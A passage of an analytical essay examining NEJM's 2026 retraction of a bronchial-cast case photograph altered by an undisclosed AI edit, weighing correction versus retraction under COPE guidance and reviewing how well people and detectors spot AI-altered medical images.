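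The segments are the easiest to check against anatomy. WHDH's *man coughs up massive blood clot shaped like bronchial tree* (2018) gives the right lung ten segmental branches, with three in the upper lobe, two in the middle and five in the lower. The left lung has slightly fewer. Wang and Mu reported casts extending from the carina into the bronchi on both sides, so there could be close to twenty branches even before counting smaller twigs. The airways keep dividing beyond the segments, so a long cast can have many more tips than the lung has segments. Tangermann reports no count from the critics, which makes "too many" hard to assess.

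A better anatomical test would be to look for branches that join up again. Airways fork on the way down and do not rejoin, so a closed loop within a single cast would be suspicious, unless it was just two pieces lying across each other. Retraction Watch and Tangermann report no comments that mention a loop.

It is fairer to ask whether a cast like this could survive removal. The cryoprobe is an ordinary tool for removing one. *Bronchoscopic management of airway foreign bodies in adults*, a review, explains that expanding gas chills the probe and that the method works on anything that contains enough water to form ice, including blood clots and mucus plugs. The operator tries to touch only the blockage with the probe, not the airway wall. A review of the technique in children, *Progress in the Application of Bronchoscopic Cryotherapy in Pediatric Pulmonary Diseases*, includes bronchial casts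 among the blockages it covers.

Rang and Li (2025), in *Transbronchoscopic cryotherapy for a giant sputum plug straddling the tracheal carina*, describe a blockage in much the same place as the one in Beijing. Their patient was a 69-year-old man with cancer who had been breathless for two days. A scan showed a dense column in his windpipe and both main bronchi. It was a plug of mucus, inflammatory fluid and dead tissue, which his doctors treated by freezing it through a bronchoscope. The case did not involve smoke, but it supports the account of a plug lying across the carina that doctors treated with a cold probe. Earlier reports of sooty and fibrin-rich casts in smoke victims make the material plausible.

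The branches might well come out whole, because they narrow away from the trunk of the cast and a pull from the trunk end draws each one into a wider passage. But the Beijing patient had a breathing tube in his windpipe, and the casts had to pass through it or come out with it, so some breakage would not be surprising. The doctors also described casts in the plural.

The strongest reply to the critics is the 2018 NEJM picture that Improbable Research shared. It shows an intact cast of the whole right bronchial tree, which a living patient brought up during what his doctors called "an extreme bout of coughing". The cast was made of blood, which NEWS.am describes as less robust than the mucus or lymph that usually forms such casts. His doctors suspected that an infection had helped the clot hold together by raising his level of fibrinogen, a protein involved in clotting. The body turns fibrinogen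 into fibrin, which also holds together many of the casts that doctors find after smoke inhalation. If a clot can come up in one piece, a tougher cast can too, and Gizmodo described the Beijing material as rubbery.

However, one of the man's surgeons, Georg Wieselthaler, called that case "very, very, very rare", according to WHDH. CBS News' *Man Coughs Up Blood Clot In The Shape Of His Lung* (2018) reports that the man died of heart failure just over a week later. The case shows that an intact cast can come from a living patient, but not that this is common. The man also coughed up his cast, whereas the Beijing doctors had to pull their patient's out.

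The even black colour could come from soot, as Wang and Mu say, or from an AI image editor smoothing the surface towards a texture it tends to produce, as *Agent Banana* describes. Nobody can tell from a printed photograph which explanation is right without knowing how the specimen looked on the day.

The critics have found nothing medically impossible in the casts. This gives the authors only limited support, because generative editors are good at producing plausible images, and an altered cast would most likely look real.

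### Processing inside the camera

Two commenters at Retraction Watch suggested that a phone may have changed the picture before anyone edited it. The authors have not said what camera they used, but a phone is a reasonable guess for an urgent bedside photograph.

A phone's automatic processing differs from what the authors describe. It starts from the light that reached the sensor and is meant to render the same scene more clearly, with each object where it was. It takes no written instructions and does not move a ruler to the top of the frame. Heavy sharpening or noise reduction could smear fine print or flatten the surface of a dark specimen, so it might have contributed to the illegible numerals or the uniform look of the casts. It would not explain why, by Mu's own account, the disorder appeared when the authors adjusted the ruler.

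The difference between a phone's processing and an AI tool's editing is partly one of degree, because a phone that sharpens a blurred patch with a trained model also adds estimated detail that the sensor did not record. The raw image of the Beijing photograph would already include any changes the phone made, so comparing it with the published picture would show only what the AI tool changed.

### What the raw image would settle

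An editor would compare the photographs by laying the original over the published version, lining them up by the casts, and subtracting one from the other. The file that Wang and Mu submitted would be better to use than the published version, because resizing and compression for the web leave faint differences all over a picture.

If the published picture differed from the original only where the ruler had been and where it was moved to, the tool had worked within a mask or something equivalent, and Mu's claim about the casts would be correct. If faint differences covered the whole picture but every branch matched in position, thickness and outline, the tool had redrawn the casts without changing anything a doctor would care about. The authors would then have been wrong about what the software did, though not about its effect. If the published picture contained a branch that was not in the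 original, or a stretch of cast that the tool had invented to fill the gap under the old ruler, the photograph would no longer be a record of what the doctors took out of the patient.

With the original photograph, the editor could also check the scale by measuring the same cast against the ruler in each version. The ratio of the two readings would show how much the tool had stretched or shrunk the ruler relative to the cast. Repeating this at several points along the ruler would show whether the error was uniform.

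Mu spoke of original images in the plural. If the doctors photographed the casts more than once, the other pictures would provide an independent check, since a real branch should appear from more than one angle. Outsiders can be confident that software redrew at least part of the ruler, but they will have no comparable evidence about whether it changed the casts until NEJM or the authors release one of these files.

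## Whether a correction would have been enough

If Mu's account is right, NEJM's editors had the original photograph and could compare it with the published one to see what the software had done to the casts. They could then have chosen a correction, a retraction, a retraction with a corrected replacement, or an expression of concern, which is a published warning that a paper may be unreliable. They chose a plain retraction and have not explained why, so outsiders can only compare that choice with the standard advice to editors and with what journals have done in other cases.

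### COPE's criteria

Much of the standard advice on when to correct a paper and when to retract it comes from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE). COPE issued the current version of its guidelines on 4 September 2025, about seven months before the Beijing report appeared. Journals can depart from the guidelines, and NEJM has not said whether it applied them here.

Under COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025), retraction is for articles so seriously flawed that readers cannot rely on their findings and conclusions. COPE lists honest error and "naive mistakes" among the possible causes, alongside misconduct, and says the purpose of retraction is to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". So even if Wang and Mu acted in good faith, as they claim and as the first commenter at Retraction Watch was willing to accept, an editor could still have to retract their report if it is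 unreliable.

Kristin Inman, an ethics manager at the American Physiological Society, turned COPE's advice into an unofficial workflow in Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines and Issues Guidance*. Inman reserves corrections for small errors that do not affect the underlying conclusions and have no link to misconduct. COPE gave similar advice in 2009, when it recommended correcting a paper if a small part of an otherwise reliable work was misleading, especially through honest error. COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2019) advised that retraction was not usually appropriate if the main findings were still reliable and a correction could deal with the problem.

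If the casts in the original match the published ones, the Beijing report passes most of this test. The patient still had a blocked airway and recovered once his doctors had cleared it. Whether there was misconduct is harder to judge. In the 2019 version, COPE gave image manipulation as an example of falsification, and Wang and Mu themselves use the term "image manipulation" in their notice. Moving a ruler to tidy a picture is very different from painting out an inconvenient result. But if the tool changed the spacing of the ruler's marks, the picture shows the wrong size for the casts, whatever the authors intended.

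COPE's 2025 guidelines also recommend retraction for "any form of misrepresentation", such as deception, fraud, identity theft or fictitious authorship, and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes the passage. Read literally, the passage fully covers the Beijing report, since the authors admit that they used AI and did not disclose it.

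I'd be wary of 

resting the whole decision on that phrase, though. The other items in the list are frauds. COPE's chair, Nancy Chescheir, told Retraction Watch that the main reason for the new version was "systematic problems with the peer review process, such as paper mills", which are businesses that sell fake papers. An author who straightens a ruler has little in common with them. The same phrase, read literally, would also catch an author who forgot to mention an AI spelling check, and few editors would retract for that. An editor still has to ask whether the AI misrepresented anything that matters.

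COPE recommends an expression of concern when doubts are substantial and credible but the editor lacks the information to choose between a correction and a retraction, or when settling the doubts will take some time, such as several months. An expression of concern would have suited the days between the PubPeer comment and the arrival of the original files. Once the editors had the files, they needed one only if the comparison was inconclusive, for instance because they could not tell whether a file had come straight from the camera.

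COPE leaves the final decision on authors' requests to the editor, unless the editor is compromised or has a conflict of interest. Retraction Watch's *Lancet journal retracts COVID-19 metformin paper* describes a team that reported problems in its own data and asked for a correction. The journal instead published an expression of concern and then, nearly two years after the request, retracted the paper. NEJM's editors were also free to propose something other than what the authors wanted, so Wang and Mu's wish to retract doesn't explain the journal's decision.

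### The argument for a correction

The best argument for a correction is that the editors could have checked the facts themselves. If the files Mu reportedly sent them supported the report, nobody would have had to take the authors' word for it. Neither side has disputed the clinical findings.

NEJM has also corrected errors that look more dangerous than a garbled ruler. Retraction Watch describes an article on nerve damage in diabetes that gave the wrong doses for several medicines. Its author had also failed to declare royalties from a questionnaire used in the article. NEJM corrected the doses and the missing disclosures soon after publication and did not retract the article. A doctor who copies a wrong dose can harm a patient, but no treatment depends on the exact length of a bronchial cast.

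In another case, researchers found that they had miscalculated the average dose of a steroid in a 2016 trial of surgery for myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The correction affected several parts of the paper. The paper's first author said the correct figures made the result stronger.

Retraction also carries a stigma. COPE may not intend it as a punishment, but an editor cannot control how an employer or colleague takes it, and the same word covers both a fabricated trial and a careless edit. Wikipedia's *Retraction in academic publishing* advises authors to retract their own work because doing so suggests integrity and may harm their reputation less than a retraction imposed by the journal. Wang and Mu got little of that benefit because most headlines presented the retraction as NEJM's.

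Corrections normally repair part of an article. A correction here would have replaced the only picture in a report whose purpose was to show that picture, so the journal would in effect have been publishing a new report under the old title.

### The argument for retraction

An ordinary research paper may have a dozen figures. If one is faulty, the authors can replace it, and the other figures and the data still support the conclusion. In Science Chronicle's *NEJM retracts Chandigarh doctors’ image for plagiarism, case concoction* (2020), Prasad Ravindranath, a former science editor of *The Hindu*, argued that a report in Images in Clinical Medicine is different because it consists of a single image. On this view the photograph is the finding, so nothing is left to correct once it is removed.

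Ravindranath was writing about an earlier retraction from the same section. On 5 December 2019, NEJM published a photograph of a bleeding retina from two eye specialists in Chandigarh, India, who attributed the injury to a tennis ball. Retraction Watch's *How a plagiarized eye image in the NEJM was discovered* (2019) describes how Rajesh Rao, an eye doctor in Michigan, recognised the picture. It was Mark Clark's prize-winning photograph of a different eye problem, which had appeared on the cover of the journal *Ophthalmology* in 2015. Rao had posted it on Instagram that March, and the NEJM version had the same cropping and filter as his post. NEJM retracted the report on 23 December.

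The argument about single images is stronger for the Chandigarh report than for the Beijing one. The Chandigarh authors had no genuine photograph of their patient, because the picture came from someone else's case. Wang and Mu say that they have a genuine photograph and that NEJM has it too. Publishing it may restore their report's evidence.

The harshest critics complained of lost trust, which is a better reason to retract. Readers of a case report can't examine the patient or repeat the procedure, so they have to rely on the doctors for nearly everything, including the oxygen readings, the position of the casts and the recovery. The original files could restore the editors' confidence, but they do little to reassure readers who can't see them.

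The authors' request for the retraction is weaker evidence in favor of retracting than it seems. The Chandigarh authors also wrote that they "would like to retract" their image, but only after Rao had exposed it, and the journal told Rao that it was "issuing a retraction today". NEJM can evidently publish a retraction in the authors' name when the pressure came from elsewhere, and Wang and Mu told Tangermann that its editors contributed to their statement too.

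The journal also had some reason to act fast. The picture had already spread through the press, and a mild warning may not stop people from using a doubtful paper. Retraction Watch found that 25 of the Covid-19 metformin paper's 45 citations came after the expression of concern. COPE wants editors to publish a retraction notice as soon as they are confident that an article is seriously flawed.

All of this explains why the altered photograph had to go. None of it explains why the original could not take its place.

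### Retraction with replacement

Journals can both retract and correct an article through a retraction with replacement. The authors identify the errors and submit a corrected version, and the journal withdraws the old article and publishes the new one, usually with a notice explaining the change. This keeps the sound parts of the work in the literature.

NEJM has retracted and replaced a much more important paper. In 2013 it published a large trial in which a Mediterranean diet appeared to prevent heart attacks and strokes. The trial's design required random assignment to diets, but the researchers had not assigned some participants at random and had not reported this. Retraction Watch's *Does the Mediterranean diet prevent heart attacks?* (2018) reports that other papers had cited the trial 1,759 times by June 2018, when NEJM retracted it and published a new version with softer claims.

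The repair came about five years after publication, but only about a year after the first public sign of trouble. In June 2017 the anaesthetist John Carlisle published a statistical check of 5,087 trials in eight journals and found questionable figures in about 2 per cent of them. A year later NEJM corrected five papers and retracted and republished a sixth, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *NEJM corrects 5 papers with flawed statistics*. Its editors could evidently sort papers by how much damage an error had done.

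A more recent example is closer to the Beijing case because the fault was an omission. *The Effect of Fluvoxamine and Metformin for Fatigue* (2026), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in March 2026, reported a trial of the two drugs in 399 Brazilian adults with Long COVID but left out information about metformin dosing. The editor-in-chief called the omission "sloppy" and "inaccurate", according to Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts, republishes paper on Long COVID treatment trial* (2026). The journal retracted the paper in October and published a repaired version the same day. A replacement does not always settle the dispute, and one researcher told Retraction Watch that the new version still left questions unanswered.

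NEJM could have done the same with the Beijing report. The new version would have carried the original photograph, with its crooked ruler, and a sentence explaining what had happened to the one first published. The retraction would have recorded the breach of the disclosure rule, which a correction might have made look trivial. Readers would still have had everything a correction offered. If the casts match, this would have been better than either a correction or the retraction NEJM published.

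Neither the journal nor the authors have publicly explained why they did not choose a correction. Perhaps the original was too poor to print in a section that selects striking pictures, or the editors no longer wanted to vouch for the authors. Perhaps Wang and Mu, with reporters writing to them, wanted the matter over. The comparison may also have revealed a difference in the casts. If so, a plain retraction was the right decision, but the notice omitted the most important reason for it.

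One more sentence in the editor's note could have removed that uncertainty. NEJM included one in its 2019 note on the Chandigarh report, writing that the clinical details "do not reflect those of the originally published case". Readers learned that the case was unsound, as well as the picture. NEJM made no comparable finding about the casts in its 2026 note. Chescheir told Retraction Watch that vague notices are "really problematic" because readers need to know what is wrong with a paper.

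### How other cases compare

NEJM acted faster on the Beijing report than it or other journals did in any of these cases:

| Case | Fault | Remedy | Time from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing casts, NEJM, 2026 | Undeclared AI edit, garbled ruler | Retraction | 11 days |
| Chandigarh eye photograph, NEJM, 2019 | Copied picture, false case details | Retraction | 18 days |
| Surgisphere heart study, NEJM, 2020 | Data that the authors could not verify | Expression of concern, then retraction | 34 days |
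| Long COVID trial, *Annals*, 2026 | Missing dosing information | Retraction with replacement | About six months |
| "Tin Man syndrome", *Medicine*, 2025 | Fake case, no documentation | Retraction, with five other reports | Under eight months |
| Mediterranean diet trial, NEJM, 2018 | Unreported lapses in random assignment | Retraction with replacement | About five years |
| Avacopan trial, NEJM, 2026 | Undisclosed changes to patients' results | Retraction | About five years |
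| Codeine case report, *The Lancet*, 2026 | Key data left out | Retraction | 20 years |

The retraction was quick partly because the case was simple. Anyone could see the ruler, and the authors confessed. The Surgisphere paper, whose data outsiders could not check, took longer to retract. Science Integrity Digest's *The Surgisphere Founder and the Melba Toast figure* (2020) describes it as a study of 8,910 Covid-19 patients in 169 hospitals, published on 1 May 2020, which linked existing heart disease to a higher risk of dying in hospital. AusDoc's *Leading journals retract key COVID-19 studies* notes that NEJM and *The Lancet* each published an expression of concern a few days before retracting. Ahmed (2020) dates both retractions to 4 June.

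Wang and Mu say they gave the journal everything it needed to check them. The "Tin Man" case, which was nearly the opposite, suggests that this should count in their favour. In 2025 the journal *Medicine* published a report of a healthy man whose heart was in his abdomen. Retraction Watch wrote on 15 August that the images appeared to come from a 2015 April Fools' joke, and a week later *Medicine* retracted the report because the authors were "unable to provide the necessary documentation". The corresponding author, Ashraf Basalilah, later admitted that the case was fake and blamed an outsider who had supplied the files.

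*Medicine* also retracted five other case reports by Basalilah and various co-authors. Its editor, Megan Larkin, told Basalilah that the concerns about those five were "not enough on their own to justify retraction", but that together with the fake case they formed a pattern. Basalilah still says the five are genuine. An editor who has caught an author once will read that author's other papers with less patience, and Wang and Mu may yet face the same treatment, even if their casts are exactly as they photographed them.

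The avacopan case is the most useful comparison on disclosure. Avacopan, sold as Tavneos, treats a rare disease in which the immune system damages small blood vessels. NEJM published the main trial in 2021 and retracted it in June 2026. According to Fierce Pharma's *Medical journal retracts Tavneos pivotal study article, complicating Amgen’s defense effort* (2026), a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigation found that people had reassessed the main results of nine patients after the trial's database was final and staff could learn who had received the drug. The article had not disclosed this. The two academic authors, whom RheumNow's *NEJM Retracts Pivotal ADVOCATE Trial of FDA-Approved Avacopan* (2026) names as David Jayne and Peter Merkel, had not known about the reassessment and asked for the retraction.

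In both cases somebody altered the evidence and did not tell the journal. Chapman (2026), in *NEJM retracts pivotal trial backing avacopan in AAV*, reports the FDA's view that the reassessment made the drug look effective when the original analysis did not support that. But nobody has shown that moving the ruler misrepresented the Beijing patient's illness. Amgen, which owns the drug, had already commissioned a fresh assessment of the trial results by people who would not know which treatment each patient had received. NEJM retracted the trial paper without waiting for it, so the journal does not always delay a retraction while someone prepares better evidence.

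The opposite danger is leaving a case report in place too long, as *The Lancet* did for 20 years before retracting one. Retraction Watch's *Lancet retracts report by former SickKids pediatrician on infant's death* (2026) describes the 2006 report of a baby who died of opioid poisoning, supposedly through the breast milk of a mother taking codeine. An institutional investigation concluded that the authors had falsified the report by omitting key data. An editor who has the underlying records, as NEJM's editors reportedly did, can avoid such a delay and still leave open the possibility of a replacement.

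### NEJM's retraction record

Retraction Watch said this was NEJM's first retraction since 2020, which appears to be right. No other NEJM retraction has come to light between those of the Surgisphere paper in June 2020 and the Beijing report in April 2026. NEJM retracted the avacopan paper about two months later.

NEJM has probably retracted 28 papers. Retraction Watch counted 25 by the end of January 2020, and the journal has since retracted the Surgisphere, Beijing and avacopan papers. This total assumes that the earlier count was complete and that no other retraction has escaped notice.

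Two of the five most recent retractions, the Chandigarh and Beijing reports, came from Images in Clinical Medicine. The 25th retraction was of a study of blood pressure readings that NEJM had published in April 2018. Dobkowski (2020), in *NEJM retracts study on ambulatory BP measurements, mortality*, reports that the study's authors asked for the retraction because of inaccuracies in their database and analyses. Their stated reason did not include misconduct, so Wang and Mu are not the only authors whose paper NEJM has retracted over what they described as a mistake.

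## Whether the journal could have caught the edit

The PubPeer commenter found the fault by reading the numbers on the tape in the published picture, without an original to compare it with. An editor could have caught the edit the same way before 18 April and stopped the report. But if the tool had moved the tape without garbling the numbers, an editor would have had nothing to notice. Experiments with other medical images suggest that people miss more than half of such alterations.

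### Whether an editor should have noticed the ruler

NEJM's *Publication Process*, a page on the journal's website in January 2021, describes several checks on research papers. At least five experts review and edit each original article, most research papers also go through a statistical review, and the editor-in-chief reads every final version. Deputy editors manage non-research content, which would include Images in Clinical Medicine, but the page lists no comparable checks for it. NEJM has not said whether an outside reviewer saw the Beijing photograph.

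The editors don't seem to have been short of time. The New England Journal of Medicine's call for climate pictures used the section's standard submission process and closed on 5 January. If Wang and Mu were responding to that call, the journal had their photograph for at least 103 days before publishing it.

For part of that time the editors may have been looking at a poor copy. According to Manusights, NEJM accepts lower-resolution pictures with a first submission and prefers them embedded in the text file, although its standard for photographs is at least 300 pixels per inch. Small numerals on a tape could be unreadable in the first version, but the production staff should have had a sharper one. NEJM also told authors in 2016 that they would receive two sets of proofs. If it still does this, including for this section of the journal, Wang and Mu had two more chances to look at the ruler.

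Hindsight probably makes the error look more obvious than it was. Tangermann wrote that the tape raised "immediate red flags", but that was after the retraction had drawn attention to it. In 2016 NEJM claimed more than 600,000 readers a week, and only one person is known to have complained about the numbers on the tape in the 11 days before the retraction. Gizmodo and Upworthy both wrote about the picture without mentioning them. Anyone could have checked the tape in a few seconds, but few people look closely at a ruler in a photograph of a black cast of somebody's airways.

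Specialists may be especially likely to overlook such things. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists three real photographs and one AI-generated picture of vitiligo, a disease that leaves pale patches on the skin. Eight of the nine trainees recognised the fake, but only eight of the 22 experienced doctors did. The group's three leading vitiligo specialists all thought it was real. Once they knew it was fake, all three pointed out that the hair in the pale patches had kept its colour, whereas in real vitiligo it often turns white.

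The specialists knew enough to catch the fake but had apparently used their knowledge to recognise the disease rather than to question the picture. The experiment suggests how an editor who knows a lot about airways might examine the casts closely without reading the tape. It used only one fake, so it can't show that experience generally makes doctors worse at spotting fakes.

The editors who handled the Beijing case had the evidence in front of them, but the copied eye photograph that the same section published in 2019 was much harder to catch. An editor could not have told from the picture alone that it showed a different patient. Rajesh Rao, who exposed it, told Retraction Watch that the picture was memorable for its colours and for the shape and position of the bleeding. He then had to search old Instagram posts and a gallery of journal covers to identify the real photographer.

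### How often people recognise altered images

Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, tested people on alterations without such an obvious mistake. They took 52 genuine images from 16 published studies and paired each with an AI-altered version that changed the experiment's apparent result. Some were western blots, in which dark bands show the presence and amount of a protein. The others showed tumours transplanted under the skin of laboratory animals.

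Twenty-four researchers with doctorates judged the images. They worked in urology, oncology or molecular biology, had more than five years' experience and regularly reviewed papers for journals. Luo and colleagues gave them no forensic training, to imitate ordinary peer review.

On average, the reviewers classified 50.5 per cent of the images correctly (their accuracy), about the same as tossing a coin. They identified 38.5 per cent of the altered images as altered (their sensitivity) and accepted 61.5 per cent of the genuine images as genuine (their specificity). They wrongly suspected the other 38.5 per cent of genuine images, so on average they were as likely to suspect a genuine image as an altered one. Individual reviewers varied widely in how suspicious they were, with a standard deviation of 18.9 percentage points in sensitivity, but much less in accuracy, where it was 6.9 points.

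Suppose that a journal receives 1,000 images and that 20 of them are altered. Reviewers performing at these rates would flag:

- 0.385 × 20 ≈ 8 altered images
- 0.385 × 980 ≈ 377 genuine images

About 2 per cent of the flagged images are altered, the same proportion as in the whole batch, so a flag doesn't help the editor identify altered images. There are also 12 altered images with no flag.

This result may not apply to the Beijing photograph. Luo and colleagues used two types of laboratory image and no clinical photographs, and they warn against applying their figures to biomedical images in general. They also discarded failed forgeries, so the reviewers saw only those that had passed a first inspection. A picture with a ruler numbered 1, 3, 4 might well have failed that inspection.

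People did somewhat better in studies that used clinical images, mainly because they seldom mistook a genuine picture for an AI one. *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes* (Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the Beijing case because its AI images were made from ordinary photographs of patients. Its 288 participants in Brazil saw the smiles of three patients after orthodontic treatment, along with AI-altered versions of the same patients' earlier photographs. Dentists recognised 39.1 per cent of the AI images and accepted 87.8 per cent of the real ones as genuine. People with no dental training recognised 41.2 per cent of the AI images.

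The study covered only three patients, and using AI to perfect a whole row of teeth is different from using it to move a ruler. But the participants also preferred the altered smiles, rating their attractiveness at 78.8 out of 100 on average, compared with 37.9 for the real results. Editors who choose pictures partly because they are striking could similarly favour edited ones without knowing it.

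In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four radiologists, who recognised 45.0 per cent of AI-made chest X-rays and accepted 92.4 per cent of real ones. They caught 56.1 per cent of the fakes generated from a written description alone, but only 34.0 per cent of those generated from a description and a real X-ray. The software behind the Beijing picture also worked from a real photograph, which would have made any change to the casts harder to see.

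People are better at spotting fake images when they expect them. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment with 17 radiologists from six countries. They first rated the technical quality of a set of X-rays without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked if they had noticed anything unusual, 41 per cent spontaneously identified AI-generated images. Once told that the set contained fakes, the radiologists distinguished real from fake with 75 per cent accuracy. NEJM's editors would have had no such warning about the Beijing photograph unless something had already made them suspicious.

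### Automatic detectors

Luo and colleagues ran the same 104 images through three commercial detectors and measured each one's area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen altered image a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

AI or Not scored 0.790, Is It AI scored 0.733 and Illuminarty scored 0.485, which is no better than chance. The difference between the first two could be due to chance. Even 0.790 overstates how useful a tool would be to an editor, who has to judge images one at a time rather than in pairs. The editor must decide how high an image has to score before investigating it, and Luo and colleagues found no threshold good enough for routine use.

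Gosselin (2025), in *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers*, tested three free detectors on 48 western blots made entirely by AI and 48 genuine blots from papers published in 2015, and found that they failed in different ways. The detector Is It AI missed only two of the fakes but wrongly flagged 22 genuine blots as AI-generated. Hive Moderation wrongly flagged only six genuine blots but missed 39 fakes. Illuminarty missed 14 fakes and wrongly flagged 28 genuine blots.

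Is It AI missed two fakes when the blots had four columns and 20 when they were cropped to two, and authors often crop their pictures. The detector's AUC was also higher on Gosselin's blots, at 0.903, than on Luo's images. Gosselin made the fakes in May 2024, nearly two years before Luo and colleagues made theirs, so improvements in image generators may explain part of the difference.

The table applies the error rates from these studies to the same batch of 1,000 images, 20 of them altered:

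| Who or what judged the images | Altered images flagged, of 20 | Genuine images flagged, of 980 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, laboratory images | 8 | 377 | 2% |
| Is It AI, western blots | 19 | 449 | 4% |
| Dentists, smile photographs | 8 | 120 | 6% |
| Radiologists, chest X-rays | 9 | 74 | 11% |

Even the radiologists would raise about eight false alarms for every correct one. The share of correct alarms falls as fakes become rarer. Gosselin calculated that if only one blot in 200 were fake, about 1 per cent of Is It AI's alarms would be correct.

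A detector that almost never flagged genuine images would be far more useful. Proofig claims on its product page, *AI-Generated Image Detection*, that its specialised tool catches 95.41 per cent of AI-generated microscope images and wrongly flags 0.0093 per cent of genuine ones. At those rates, an editor with the batch of 1,000 images would get 19 correct flags and probably no false ones. These are the company's own figures, and the page does not list ordinary clinical photographs among the images the tool handles.

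A detector can also do very well on one kind of image and poorly on another. AI or Not advertises that its product detected 100 per cent of fake X-rays in a test, but the same product scored 0.790 on Luo's laboratory images. None of these tests used a photograph in which AI had moved one object, so nobody knows how any of the detectors would have scored the Beijing picture. NEJM would have learned from a correct alarm that AI was involved, which Wang and Mu should have disclosed themselves, but not whether the software had altered the casts.

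### Checks that do not depend on spotting a fake

Because neither reviewers nor detectors did well enough, Luo and colleagues propose that journals require the original, uncropped images with every submission. This would have been the best check for the Beijing report. An editor with both pictures would have seen the ruler in two positions, even if the tool had reproduced every number perfectly. The requirement might also have prompted Wang and Mu to explain the edit before publication, or to send only the original.

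A rule that applies to everyone also avoids false alarms, since editors do not have to decide whom to suspect. It would add little work in a section built around single pictures, particularly if editors asked for the originals of only the pictures they had decided to print.

An editor who already has the original image only has to see whether the submitted one differs from it. In *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning*, people had a harder task, because they saw a real X-ray beside an altered one and had to guess which was real. They were right 67.4 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 63.7 per cent they managed with single images.

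NEJM apparently could have made this comparison, since Manusights reports that its editors may ask for original, unprocessed image files at any time. Mu says that the journal has the files but has not said publicly when it received them. If they came with the submission, NEJM could have compared the pictures before publication. The editors did not use their right to request the files before publication if they received them only after the PubPeer complaint.

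Requiring originals works less well against fraud, because a dishonest author can alter a picture and submit the result as the original. It can still stop authors who have nothing plausible to send. *Medicine* retracted the "Tin Man" report after its authors failed to produce their documentation, and the journal might not have published the report if an editor had asked for the documentation first.

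Luo and colleagues also want journals to check metadata, the information a camera stores in a picture file, such as the date and camera model. An AI tool that generates a new picture often produces a file without the camera's data, so this check could well have flagged the Beijing photograph. But screenshots and many messaging apps also remove the data, and so can pasting a picture into a text file, which is how NEJM prefers to receive figures at first. Missing metadata is therefore poor evidence of tampering, though it is a good reason to ask for the original.

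A signed provenance record is harder to forge. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works roughly as follows:

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short code derived from the contents of the picture, and signs it with a secret key.
2. Anyone who later receives the picture can recalculate the hash. If the picture has changed, the two codes no longer match.
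3. Editing software that supports the standard adds its own signed entry, describing the change and linking the new version to the old one.

If the doctors' camera and AI tool had both supported the standard, the record could have shown NEJM when the photograph was taken and that an AI tool had edited it. Otherwise, the record would have been incomplete or missing. Many genuine photographs have no such record, so the editors could have concluded little from its absence.

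RSNA recommends a similar safeguard for X-rays, a cryptographic signature that links each image to the technologist who took it. This suits a radiology department, where every image comes from the hospital's own machines. But a hurried bedside photograph of a specimen, quite possibly taken on a phone, may never pass through such a system.

RSNA also recommends invisible watermarks, which embed ownership or identity data in the picture itself. Some AI companies put such watermarks in the images their tools produce. If the tool that produced the Beijing picture had added one, and NEJM had the software to read it, the journal could have detected that the picture came from an AI tool. The watermark would not have shown that the ruler had moved or whether the casts had changed.

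Luo and colleagues also propose that peer reviewers look for biological inconsistencies instead of traces of editing. That would probably have missed this edit, because nobody has identified anything anatomically impossible in the casts. The error was in the tape measure, and an editor could have caught it by reading every scale and label in the picture.

### How these cases come to light

In the Beijing, Chandigarh and "Tin Man" cases, outsiders pointed out the problems after publication. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* credits "sleuths", people who search published papers for errors and fraud, with questioning the "Tin Man" images. These examples make journal failures look more common than they are, since an editor who catches an altered picture before publication has no reason to announce it. There is no known count of the AI-related faults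 that editors themselves find in medical papers.

In *Characteristics of retracted articles with computer-aided or computer-generated content*, Li, Li and Ding (2025) analysed 1,743 retracted medical articles from the Retraction Watch database. Journals took an average of 545 days to retract them, about 50 times as long as the New England Journal took to retract the Beijing report.

That comparison is somewhat too favorable to NEJM. The category covers all kinds of computer-generated content, not just pictures, and many of the articles came from one journal, Hindawi's *Journal of Healthcare Engineering*. More of them appeared in 2022 than in any other year, before the current generation of image editors was released. A journal investigating hundreds of doubtful papers will take longer than one that received a complaint about a single ruler and a prompt admission from the authors.

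Li and colleagues recommend better screening technology and a clearer understanding of the rules among researchers. Others put more of the blame on what journals reward. In *Image fraud in nuclear medicine research*, a survey of people in that field, 214 of 282 respondents attributed image falsification to pressure to publish in prestigious journals, 165 to competition for funding and jobs, and 159 to the expectation of visually appealing images. These are opinions about why other people cheat, so they can't establish the causes.

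The expectation of attractive images does fit the Beijing case, even if Wang and Mu did not intend to deceive anyone. They wanted a neater picture, and NEJM had asked doctors for striking ones. If the editors had said they would gladly print a photo with a crooked ruler, Wang and Mu would have had less reason to straighten it. Such a statement would do little to stop someone determined to commit fraud, but it would take the journal almost no effort.

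Fifty-eight per cent of the survey's respondents rated journal policies, peer review and institutional guidelines as not very effective or not effective at all against image falsification, and only 3 per cent called them highly effective. Most respondents blamed the pressure to publish, but the most commonly suggested remedy was stricter journal policies and image checks.

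## Whether journals should ban AI edits or require disclosure

A stricter policy helps only if authors know about it, and it is still unclear what NEJM's policy on AI edits was when Wang and Mu submitted their photograph. The editor's note and the press describe a duty to disclose such edits, while a commercial guide for authors describes a ban. Under a ban, the Beijing photograph would have been unacceptable even if Wang and Mu had disclosed the edits.

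### What NEJM's rules were

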